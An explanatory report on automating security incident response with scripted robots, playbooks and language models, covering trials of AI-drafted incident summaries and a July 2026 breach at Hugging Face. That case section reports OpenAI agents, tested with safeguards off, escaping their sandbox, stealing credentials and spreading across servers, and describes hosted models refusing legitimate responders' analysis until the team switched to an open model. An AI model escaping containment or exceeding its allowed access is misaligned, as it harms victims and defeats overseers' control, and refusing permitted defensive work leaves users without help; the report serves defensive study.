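# Automated incident response with robotic process automation and generative AI: what it can safely do and where human oversight must remain

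## Incidents, responders and three kinds of automation

Incident response is the work an organisation does when someone breaks into its computer systems or those systems fail. Responders find out what happened, limit the damage, repair it and restore service. Software has long helped with parts of this work, mostly by sorting alarms. It can now also cut off accounts and machines without human approval, and generative AI can write up an incident, investigate it and, if connected to the necessary systems, attempt a repair.

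"Incident" has a narrow sense and a wide one. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses the narrow sense, defining an incident as an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks security rules. All its examples involve an attacker, and it leaves aside power failures, which it calls "adverse events". Engineers who run online services call any serious outage an incident, whether or not an attacker caused it. The wide sense suits the study of automation better, because software that responds to breaches and software that responds to outages act on the same machines and can do the same harm. An attack and an ordinary outage can also look alike in the first minutes. In one of NIST's examples,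 an attacker floods a service with connection requests until ordinary users cannot reach it, which those users would call an outage.

### One breach, from alert to review

An invented furniture wholesaler has 400 staff. At 10:02 on a Tuesday, a clerk in the accounts office clicks an advert and installs what looks like a free PDF reader. The program also lets an outsider control the clerk's laptop.

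The wholesaler has a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations employ such a team and others hire a contractor's. The SOC relies on two sorts of tool. The first, endpoint detection and response, is a program on every computer that records what runs there and can disconnect the machine from the network. The second, security information and event management (SIEM), gathers the logs that computers, firewalls and applications keep of logins and other events. It compares these logs with rules and with a baseline of normal activity. When something matches a rule, the tool raises an alert.

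Machines have to do the first sorting because there are too many events for people to review. CrowdStrike, which monitors customers' systems for a fee, analyses 7 trillion events a day and narrows them to 14 million leads, according to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). The company's customers receive about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

At 10:04 the monitoring program on the clerk's laptop raises an alert that an unfamiliar application is reading saved passwords. A SOC analyst has to decide whether this is an attack or a false positive, meaning an alarm (or an action that follows from one) where there was no attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), joint guidance from several governments, warns of "alert fatigue", in which analysts overwhelmed by false alarms miss the real one or get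 to it late. Rules that are not sensitive enough cause the opposite error, in which a real attack raises no alert and a team that depends on its alerts may not notice.

The analyst searches the SIEM for the clerk's account and finds a login to the company's file server at 10:09. The clerk tells the analyst by phone that they did not log in. Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident when the evidence meets criteria the organisation has already set. The analyst declares one at 10:15, and an incident lead takes over coordination.

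Next comes containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading before removing its cause. The analyst disconnects the laptop and suspends the clerk's account, which company policy authorises every analyst to do. The intruder has also been on the file server, but the warehouse gets its picking lists from that server, and no lorry can leave without them. NIST's guidance allows an organisation's leadership to keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. So the incident lead rings the operations director, who is in a meeting and agrees at 10:41.

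The incident is contained but not over. The malicious program is still on the laptop, and at 10:22 the intruder created a new administrator account on the server, which nobody has noticed yet. If staff reconnected the two machines now, the intrusion would resume. To end it, the responders must delete the program, disable every account the intruder used or created, and close the way in, a step NIST calls eradication. They therefore have to look for the same traces on machines that raised no alert, and Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search lets an incident continue elsewhere unseen. The incident lead must also choose between removing the intruder at once and investigating longer to learn how far the access extends.

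In recovery, technical staff restore the server from a backup, after checking that the backup is clean, and the manager who owns the warehouse system confirms that the picking lists are right. The company's lawyer works out whether the customer records on the server oblige it to notify a regulator, and a designated person makes the call. Once the incident lead declares the recovery complete, the team writes a review of what happened, what the responders did and what should change. The stages overlap in practice. Responders often start recovering some systems while they are still searching others, and NIST's newer guidance urges them to share lessons as they find them, without waiting for the end.

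An outage goes through much the same stages. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering website stops working after a faulty update. A monitor that counts errors alerts the engineer on call. Containment means halting the update before it reaches the remaining servers. Reversing the update often removes the cause as well, so many outages are easier to end than a breach. A fault also doesn't react to the response, as an intruder might by switching to another account when one is locked.

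### What fixes the next step

Software could have taken several of the steps in that story. Such software comes in three kinds, which differ in what determines their next action and in how they fail.

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that follows a fixed script someone has written or recorded, often by operating the same screens a person would. To suspend the clerk's account, an RPA robot opens the administration page, logs in, types the name into the search box and presses the button. RPA is useful when an old system has no interface for other programs, but it fails when the screen differs from what the script expects.

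Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared a scripted robot with an AI agent on a task unrelated to security. Both fetched breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, in two rounds a week apart. The robot decided correctly on 98.9% of the documents and took 16 seconds per patient, while the agent decided correctly on 96.5% and took 207 seconds. The robot's few errors occurred because its script picked the largest frame on the page, which was sometimes the wrong frame or had not finished loading. The errors stopped once the team corrected that rule. The agent was less predictable. It missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the team left the reason for later work. The comparison somewhat favors the robot, since the portal kept the same layout throughout and the agent ran on a small model from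 2025.

A playbook is a written sequence of response steps for one type of incident, which people, software or both carry out. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks across an organisation's security tools. To suspend the clerk's account, it sends a request directly to the system that holds the accounts, through an interface built for programs, and receives a confirmation or an error. Because it does not work through the screen, a redesigned page does not affect it. People still fix the sequence in advance, including its branches. For example, a playbook might require approval before suspending an administrator's account. This approval step stops the automation until a named person allows it to continue.

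A playbook typically fails by carrying out its steps correctly when they are not needed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake a user's or system's normal behaviour for an attack, isolate that user or system and disrupt the service. Errors in the SIEM's alerts carry over into the response. The agencies therefore consider SOAR usually unsuitable for an organisation that has no SIEM, has only a new one, or lacks an experienced security team.

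A large language model (LLM) is a type of generative AI that produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) stresses that this is all an LLM can do by itself. It affects the world when the software around it treats some of that text as a command. For example, the model writes a request to suspend an account in an agreed format. The surrounding program, which holds the passwords and connections, carries out the request and returns the result to the model.

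The same model can therefore do two quite different jobs. It can draft a summary for the operations director, who reads it and decides. Or it can work as an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out through tools. An agent typically runs in a loop: it reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the task complete. (Weber uses "agent" more broadly, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. In the narrower sense the word marks the point where nobody has written the sequence down beforehand.)

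Language models are prone to hallucination, output that reads plausibly but is false or, in a plan, unhelpful. A careful reader may catch a false sentence in a draft, but an agent bases its next action on it. If the agent misreads a log and concludes that the intruder came in through the backup system, it may then disconnect the backups.

Commercial products mix these kinds. Weber describes workflow platforms, including RPA products, that now use a language model as one step in an otherwise fixed sequence, for instance to read an incoming message and route it to the right person. These workflows typically run unattended, and people see intermediate results only at checkpoints, if the designers included any. Product names are a partial guide to the kind of automation. In the vendor material Weber surveyed, "copilot" tends to mean that the user confirms each step, while "agent" tends to mean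 a system that plans and runs several steps and shows the user only the outcome.

### Minutes, and the cost of being wrong

The main argument for letting software contain an incident by itself is speed. Security companies measure breakout time, the interval between an intruder's entry and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Some thefts don't require that move. CrowdStrike later described a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The wholesaler's 26-minute wait for its operations director was long by that standard.

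Some criminals only break in, then hand their access to a second group that does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It advises defenders to treat a routine malware alert, like the one on the clerk's laptop, as the sign of a worse intrusion about to start. However, the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which leaves very little to hand over. Hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell help with incidents, so they have a commercial interest in stressing the need for speed. By Mandiant's own count, the median intrusion went unnoticed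 for 14 days, and faster containment does not shorten that delay.

A response can also do damage by itself. Suppose the PDF reader had been genuine and the wholesaler's IT department had just installed it on all 400 computers. A playbook that isolates any machine where an unfamiliar program accesses saved passwords could have shut the company down by ten past ten, even though there was no attack.

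How bad such a mistake is depends largely on the action's reach and reversibility, and the cases that follow differ most in these two properties. *Reach* is how many people, machines or services an action can affect if it is wrong. An action is *reversible* if someone can undo it quickly and completely, for example by reconnecting an isolated laptop. Nelson and colleagues discuss similar ideas without using either word. They mention leaders' authority over high-impact actions and suggest considering how long a containment measure will stay in place, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent solution.

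An action's reach and its reversibility vary separately. Permanently deleting one mailbox affects few people but cannot be undone, while disconnecting every office for a minute affects the whole organization but is easy to undo. A draft summary in an analyst's folder reaches almost no one. The same text on a public status page reaches many people, and a correction will not reach everyone who read it.

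Neither property is always visible beforehand. An account that looks like one person's may also run the overnight payroll, so suspending it could disrupt that too. Reconnecting the file server takes seconds, but it does not undo the deliveries missed while it was offline. Waiting can do as much harm. If the intruder copies the customer records while the director is in a meeting, nobody can get the copies back. Losing one laptop for an hour to a false alarm does far less harm.

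## Drafting incident summaries and outage updates with generative AI

During an incident, responders write summaries and updates for executives, lawyers, the teams that own the affected systems and, if a service is down, its customers. A language model can draft these without changing any account or machine, so a wrong draft can do harm only by misleading people who read it before someone corrects it.

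### Google's trial, and a stricter one

Google (2024) described an early trial of drafting incident summaries with a language model on its security blog. Its staff estimated that a thorough summary takes nearly an hour to write and that more complex messages can take several. Google showed security teams 50 summaries written by staff, including native and non-native English speakers, and 50 written by the model, without revealing who had written which. The teams rated the model's summaries 10% higher, and Google reported that these covered all the key points. On a sample of 300 summaries, drafting with the model took 51% less time, a saving of about half an hour on a thorough summary, based on the company's own estimate.

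Google still required a person to review every draft. The worst failures came when the notes on an incident were brief compared with the instructions. The model then made up most of the summary and got the key points wrong. Google fixed this with ordinary code that skips the model when the notes run to fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a person writes the summary instead. This rule matters most at the start of an incident, when the notes are a few lines long and people are waiting for updates.

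The team then used the model to draft updates for executives, which have separate sections on cause, impact and mitigation. The drafts cut writing time by 53%, and Google judged them at least as accurate as those written by its incident commanders.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a later study mostly by Google staff, had less favorable results for AI summaries. It used 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, coin mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, summarized each incident from its full ticket (the running record that responders keep as they work), excluding the final summary. Fifteen security analysts then read the tickets and chose between the original human summary and the model's, which were unlabeled. They preferred the human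 summary in 128 of 211 comparisons, or 61%.

The analysts said the model had left out important details in 35% of the comparisons and got something wrong in 42%. One summary gave the incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Another implied that security software had blocked an infection before it ran, although its first stage had run. A third ended by saying the project's owner was "working to improve security measures", which nobody had recorded. The model did worst on malware incidents, where analysts chose the human summary 79% of the time. For phishing and coin mining, they chose the human and model summaries about equally often.

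The human summaries also left things out. In 41% of the comparisons, the analysts credited the model with details missing from the human summary. But they found factual errors in the human text only 4% of the time, whereas the model both omitted and invented details.

The model beat the human writers in 2024 but lost to them in the later study, and much of the gap could come from whether the raters had read the ticket. Kramer's analysts read it before choosing, while Google's post does not mention whether its raters did. A fluent false sentence reads as well as a true one to someone who has not seen the record. The two trials may also have used different models.

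Kramer and colleagues then tested Google's arrangement, in which a person edits the model's draft. Analysts corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the 75 drafts, and changed more than about a quarter of the text in half of all drafts. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but with a sample of that size the difference could be due to chance. The analysts may have spent most of that time reading an unfamiliar ticket, which a responder who had worked on the incident would not need to do.

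Two analysts who had taken no part in the earlier rounds preferred the edited summaries to the originals in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and rated another 17 equal. That figure probably overstates the model's contribution, because responders wrote the originals in the middle of their working day, while the analysts who edited the drafts had a closed ticket and time to study it. Kramer's team also asked analysts to write some summaries from scratch under the same conditions, but the judges did not compare the edited drafts with those, so the 77% reflects both the model's draft and the second look at the ticket.

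Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey, seven preferred to start from a draft and five from a blank page. Several found the fact-checking tiring, and one said that fixing a draft with invented facts took longer than writing a new summary. Another valued writing summaries because it made them step back from the details and check that every line of inquiry had an answer. If a model writes the summary, nobody makes that check unless the team adds it elsewhere in the process, and measurements of time saved don't account for its loss.

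### What newer models do with raw logs

Security vendors now sell the kind of summary feature that Google built for itself. Symantec's *AI at the Front Lines of Cybersecurity Defense* describes summaries that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes inside the company's product, and promises that they "win back hours, even days". This claim comes from the company selling the product, and it refers to the time analysts take to understand an incident, so it is not comparable with Google's 51%.

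*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026), by researchers at the monitoring company Dynatrace, tested newer models on a harder task. The models received only logs, without the account of what responders think happened that a ticket contains. The researchers selected 90 public reports of real incidents, built an artificial log for each (56,000 lines on average), and asked models to explain how the system was arranged, what happened in each phase and why. The models could run their own analysis code on the logs.

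Two other language models graded each answer against a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers consider an account reliable if it scores at least 0.75, a "good match". GPT-5.4 came closest with 0.73, taking about seven minutes and $1.56 per incident at its medium setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Both models date from early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones, which may well score 0.75 or higher.

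The leading models came close to full marks on the overall diagnosis but lost points on the order of events and the evidence for each claim. In its weakest answers on evidence, GPT-5.4 had mostly skipped or misread the log lines that mattered. A reviewer with five minutes should probably spend them on the times, counts and cited evidence, because the overall diagnosis is the part most likely to be right. Real production logs are messier than the ones tested. The graders also never saw the logs, so their marks depend on the reference summaries being faithful to them.

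### From the ticket to an approved text

A drafting system collects the incident record, removes secrets, prompts the model, checks the claims, gets approval and publishes the text. Google's tool and Kramer's experiments together document most of these steps.

Collecting information for a summary is difficult because tickets can contain contradictory entries. Kramer and colleagues point out that analysts write down hypotheses as they work, so a ticket can hold a guess from 10:20 and the fact that disproved it at 11:05. With Google's first prompts, the model included irrelevant material from email threads and had difficulty identifying the latest information. A collector should therefore keep the time and author of every entry. For logs, ordinary code can do some of the work in advance. Iakovlev and colleagues examined ten of GPT-5.4's runs and found that a script could have computed 21% of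 the results from its analysis code beforehand, such as the number of errors per minute.

Tickets can also contain secrets, because people under pressure paste in passwords, access keys and customers' names. Google replaced long stretches of code and logs with a short marker to save space and reduce hallucination, which also keeps any passwords in those stretches away from the model. It also turned off logging in every part of the system and did not allow the text to be used to train the model. The prompt in Kramer's study told the model to leave sensitive data out of the summary, a weaker safeguard because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

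Some organisations will not send incident data to an outside company. Kramer's team ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason. One alternative is to run a downloadable model in-house, but the quality is somewhat lower. The best downloadable model that Iakovlev and colleagues tested scored 0.49.

The prompt then sets the structure. Google labelled each part of the record (title, impact, actions taken, comments) to match the company's templates. A short first instruction produced summaries that were too long and left out the incident's impact. A more detailed second version explained what a good summary contains, but the model still sometimes presented a hypothesis as a conclusion. The third added two summaries written by people as examples and produced the text that Google gave its raters. Kramer's prompt, which the same response team had developed, also contained two examples.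 It asked for two or three sentences on what happened, what the investigation found, what responders did and where things stood. It ended by telling the model to "stick to facts", but the analysts still found errors in 42% of comparisons, so prompt wording alone does not prevent them.

The remaining step is to check each claim against its source. In a careful design, every sentence of the draft links to the entry that supports it. Kramer and colleagues suggest having the model review its own summary and tie each finding to something an analyst recorded, though they did not test this. Simple code can confirm that a time or number in the draft also appears in the entry. But someone has to read the entry to catch an error like the codename mistaken for the name of a virus, because the codename really was in the ticket.

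At Google, a responder presses a "Generate Summary" button and the model's draft appears in a text box, where the responder can accept it, edit it, or discard it and start again. A tired reviewer may accept a draft without reading it closely. Kramer and colleagues recommend that analysts regularly recheck a sample of finished summaries, including those that people wrote unaided. Software can publish the text, provided it posts exactly what the person approved. If a person or model shortens the text afterwards, the approval no longer covers it.

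### An outage update, and what was wrong with it

A customer update goes through the same steps under worse conditions. The incident is still going on, and customers cannot see the ticket but make decisions based on what they read. A shop that buys from the furniture wholesaler, for example, will decide whether to wait or order its chairs elsewhere.

Suppose the wholesaler's ordering website starts to fail one afternoon, and the ticket looks like this at 14:33.

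| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Monitor: 38% of checkouts on the website are failing |
| 14:05 | Engineer on call: an update went out at 13:55, might be the cause |
| 14:11 | Engineer: payment supplier reports slow responses since 13:50 |
| 14:16 | Support desk: customers on the phone app can't log in |
| 14:24 | Engineer: reversing the update, starting with ord-db-02 |
| 14:31 | Engineer: half the servers done, failures down to 27%, maybe 20 more minutes if nothing else turns up |

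The support desk asks the drafting tool for an update, and the model produces this:

> A faulty software update has caused errors at checkout on our website. Our engineers are reversing the update on ord-db-02 and our other servers, and normal service will resume at 14:51. We apologise for any inconvenience.

The draft is clear and polite but unfit to publish. It presents the update as the cause, although the engineer wrote only that it *might* be, and the payment supplier's trouble began five minutes before the update went out. Google's team also saw guesses turn into conclusions with its second prompt. Similarly, "Maybe 20 more minutes if nothing else turns up" has become a recovery time of 14:51, and customers will hold their orders until then. The server name is accurate but of no use to customers, and it reveals something about the company's network to a would-be intruder. The draft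 also leaves out phone app users, who will conclude that the problem is on their side or ring the support desk.

The incident lead, who has to approve the text, rewrites it:

> Some customers have been unable to complete orders on our website since about 14:00. Customers who use our phone app are also unable to log in. Fewer website orders are failing now, but the problem is not over and we are still looking for the cause. We will post another update by 15:00.

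The new version still promises a time, but it is the time of the next status update, which the company controls. Suppose the engineer finishes rolling back the update at 14:55 and 15% of checkouts still fail because the payment supplier had been causing those failures all along. The new version would need no correction, while the model's draft would have been wrong about the cause and missed its deadline by four minutes.

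Matching each sentence in the draft to a ticket entry exposes the faults in the cause and the recovery time, as long as the reviewer notices "might" and "maybe". This check misses the server name, because the ticket contains it. Software that strips a list of internal names from every draft would catch it more reliably than a person would. The missing app users are the hardest fault to catch, because there is no sentence to check. The reviewer also has to go through the ticket for every group of affected people and find the line in the draft that covers them. This takes about a minute and is worth doing, because omissions were the second most common complaint in Kramer's study.

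A company could reasonably let software post one kind of update without approval, a fixed sentence that a person wrote beforehand, such as "We are investigating problems with checkout". A monitor triggers it when failures pass a set level, and no language model is needed. A false alarm would only mildly worry some customers for a few minutes.

### Notices to regulators and investors

A status update is voluntary, and the company can correct it an hour later. For a legal notice, the law sets who must receive it, by when, and often what it must contain. The deadline usually runs from when the company comes to believe or decide something, so the timing depends on human judgement. The notice also becomes part of an official record that a regulator or court may later compare with what the company knew at the time.

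The main deadlines in Europe and the United States are these. The European figures are those in the laws as adopted.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection) | Organisations responsible for personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, to a national authority | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
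| DORA (EU finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; interim report 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the interim one |
| SEC rule (US) | Listed companies, to investors in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
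| CIRCIA (US), not yet in force | Companies in 16 critical sectors, to the cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |

Some of these deadlines may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving organisations 96 hours to notify the authority of a breach under GDPR, and requiring notification only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk. A company should check whether that proposal has become law before relying on the current or proposed deadline. Each member state writes the NIS2 directive into its own law, so the details vary by country.

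In the United States, CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final CIRCIA rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). In *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, with an exception for companies that already report to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, but as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes, nobody has to report under CIRCIA until the final rule takes effect, and its text will determine who is covered.

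Banks object to the SEC rule because it makes them disclose material cyber incidents to the public as well as to their regulators. An incident is "material" if a reasonable investor would want to know about it. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports that banks want the SEC to cut the rule as part of its wider review of company disclosures. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the banking associations have jointly asked the SEC to rescind the specific filing for cyber incidents and return to a general, principles-based approach. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), from late November, describes what looks like a line-by-line review of the SEC's non-financial disclosure rules, and some of the agency's projects could produce final rules in early 2027. Meanwhile, listed companies still have to file, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting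 Mandates* notes for companies preparing for CIRCIA.

The organisation that files a notice is responsible for its content, whoever drafted it. DORA sets a similar rule for outsourcing, under which a financial firm may pay another company to submit its reports but remains fully responsible for them. A language model, unlike an outside company, cannot take on any of the blame. In an SEC filing, an officer signs on the company's behalf, and investors who relied on a false statement may sue.

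Much of the work around a notice is better suited to plain automation than to a language model. Mondaq's advice on CIRCIA includes keeping a list of every reporting obligation, with its trigger, deadline and required information. A playbook can hold that list, start a countdown when the incident lead declares an incident, and alert the lawyer. A model can then pull the facts for each field of the form from the ticket. On CISA's new reporting form, which MeriTalk covers, organisations state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, so that the agency can connect attacks on different organisations. An error in even one field could hide such a connection or suggest a false one.

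The furniture wholesaler's breach shows why deciding what a notice can claim takes judgement. The analyst declared an incident at 10:15 on a Tuesday, knowing that the intruder had logged in to the server that held customer records. If GDPR applies and the company's lawyer treats that as the moment of awareness, the notice is due by 10:15 on Friday. By Thursday the responders still can't tell whether the intruder copied anything. A model drafting from a ticket full of half-confirmed entries might write that the attacker stole customer data, or that no data was affected. Either sentence would claim something the company doesn't know. GDPR allows organisations to supply information in phases, so the lawyer can file on time, stating that an intruder had access to the records and that the company does not yet know whether anyone copied them.

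## Investigating a breach with AI: Hugging Face, July 2026

A company must work out from its logs what an intruder copied before it can tell regulators or customers. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents produced a timeline and some lists, which, like a drafted summary, changed no systems.

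The intruder was also a system of AI agents. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards off, inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there. The recorded activity runs from 9 to 13 July, though most of it in the first two days took place outside Hugging Face's own systems. On Saturday 11 July the agents got into the servers that process uploaded datasets. Over the weekend they collected credentials (passwords and access keys) and spread to several clusters (groups of linked servers). Hugging Face did not learn that the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July.

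### An alert that called nobody

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credited AI with discovering the breach. A language model triages the signals from the company's security tools, separating the few that matter from everyday noise. Several signals, each weak by itself, together pointed to a break-in. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, described the agents' early probing as a series of low-confidence events, none serious enough to escalate.

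Hugging Face's security tools correctly detected the intrusion, but the warning did not reach anyone in time. The company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. According to a summary by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security tools had produced signals, but the alert was never given the severity it deserved. In *The Suspect Is New. The Doors Are Not*, Fazio (2026), a former detective who now works for a security vendor, writes that the system identified a break-in but filed the finding as routine and alerted nobody. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's defences had earlier blocked a stream of attempts over several days without anyone noticing. Many SIEM systems log blocked attempts as merely informational because the defence worked.

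Hugging Face has not published how long the alert waited, but the recorded times show that an alert about the break-in itself waited less than 58 hours. The agents first got data out of a production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. The wait could have been far shorter, depending on when the software connected the signals. In its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face dated the detection and response to "earlier this week", which suggests that people took up the case on Monday, or on Sunday at the earliest.

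The agents carried out 7,677 of their recovered actions on Saturday and about 5,000 more on Sunday and Monday. At 22:43 UTC on Saturday, 18 hours after they first got data out, they used one badly configured credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters. If the alert had already fired by that afternoon, a responder could have cut them off while they held little more than the data-processing servers.

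Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. This doesn't require AI, since a fixed rule can page someone whenever the triage model links signals from several systems. Kaspersky recommends a similar rule that raises the priority of blocked attempts when their number jumps. The drawback is more false positives at night, which increase the risk of alert fatigue. Kaspersky also advises companies to rehearse at night and at weekends to find out how quickly the right people respond, and a Saturday rehearsal might have exposed the fault in Hugging Face's alerting.

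### Ordinary repairs, and a timeline built by agents

Hugging Face reports a conventional response. The company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run, called in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. The company says its teams did this work around the clock and does not mention a model taking any of these steps.

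Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by security chiefs, adds that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left code from the test across the systems, and responders could not tell it from real malware. Rebuilding is expensive, but it saves the team from deciding what every suspicious file was for.

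Hugging Face's analysis agents worked mostly on finding out which credentials the intruding agents had taken and whose data they had seen. The team obtained some of the intruder's own logs from an outside machine that the intruding agents had used as a base, and matched them with records from its own platform. Hugging Face then ran its agents over the whole log to put events in order, list the signs of compromise to look for elsewhere, find every credential the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The final reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups.

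Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the intruder had scrambled its traffic. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the leaked secrets. After the team reproduced the scrambling key, it found four times as many. If the company had relied on the first scan to decide which credentials to replace, about three-quarters of the leaked ones could have remained usable, unless its precautionary replacements happened to include them.

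HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes how the AI security company found two public repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files. The company retrieved 510 files, including a cloud credential that had been live during the attack and a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone who found the repositories at the right time could have copied and used both credentials.

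Hugging Face estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually take days, though it ran no comparison. Its engineers also call rebuilding 17,600 actions by hand impractical, which seems plausible. Despite the faster log analysis, the company was still working out on 16 July whether customer or partner data was affected. On 27 July it reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test, along with operational records of search queries.

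A timeline from a language model can contain the same omissions and inventions as a model's incident summary, and the evidence in this case made such errors more likely. The intruder was also a language model, and it left thousands of lines of hallucinated log text, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*. HiddenLayer found that it had written the same tool three times and run duplicate processes side by side. An apparent decoy in this log may therefore not have been deliberate, and an analyst, human or model, who looked for a plan behind every step would have inferred plans that never existed.

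One independent check supported Hugging Face's investigation. When OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among their files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The published counts of stolen datasets differ. According to Help Net Security's report on the post-mortem, the agents took three partial datasets, but Hugging Face's timeline lists five. The team recovered 17,600 actions, but the agents may have taken many more. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack.

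### When the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models hosted by other companies. This required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its first disclosure did not name the products, but according to noze, the later timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

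The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. Kramer's team ruled out some outside models for incident summaries because of the same concern.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. Lee is blunter: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The advice is sound for companies that can follow it, but Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* objects that few can, because Hugging Face's business is hosting models and it already had the processors and engineers. The furniture wholesaler has neither, so it would have to ask its security contractor which model the contractor would use if the usual one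 refused.

The refusals soon led to an argument about policy. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that people in the middle of an incident need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. Nvidia also cited the case when it announced an alliance for open security models. Hugging Face and Nvidia both gain when people use open models, because Hugging Face distributes them and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Even so, the complaint is fair, because the refusals affected a legitimate user when it urgently needed help.

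The case for keeping the safeguards also rests on the fact that a provider sees only the text it receives. A request to explain a piece of attack code looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from a criminal who wants to improve the code, so a provider that answers everyone helps both. Providers had another reason to be strict, Forlini notes, because in June the US government had blocked distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get round one model's limits on hacking tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but disputed that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that rigorous testing before release should settle whether open models raise the risk. His doubt applies to GLM 5.2, which will do the same tasks for an intruder as for a responder.

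The intrusion is evidence for safeguards, because the models that carried it out were running without them. OpenAI reports that the filters on its commercial products, which do the same job as the ones that stopped Hugging Face, would have flagged the models' work on the test as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, and their tendency to break into off-limits systems fell to less than 1% of the previous level. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the finding is plausible. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures".

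Vetted access is a compromise between the two positions. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes in which security teams prove who they are and then get a model that refuses less. Vetting identifies the user, which the safeguards did not do. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after the incident. Applications take time, so a team has to apply before an attack, and it would still need its own model for evidence it cannot send to an outside company. The refusals probably did limited harm in this case, since Hugging Face says it finished its analysis within hours. A team without a second model would have had to read 17,000 events itself.

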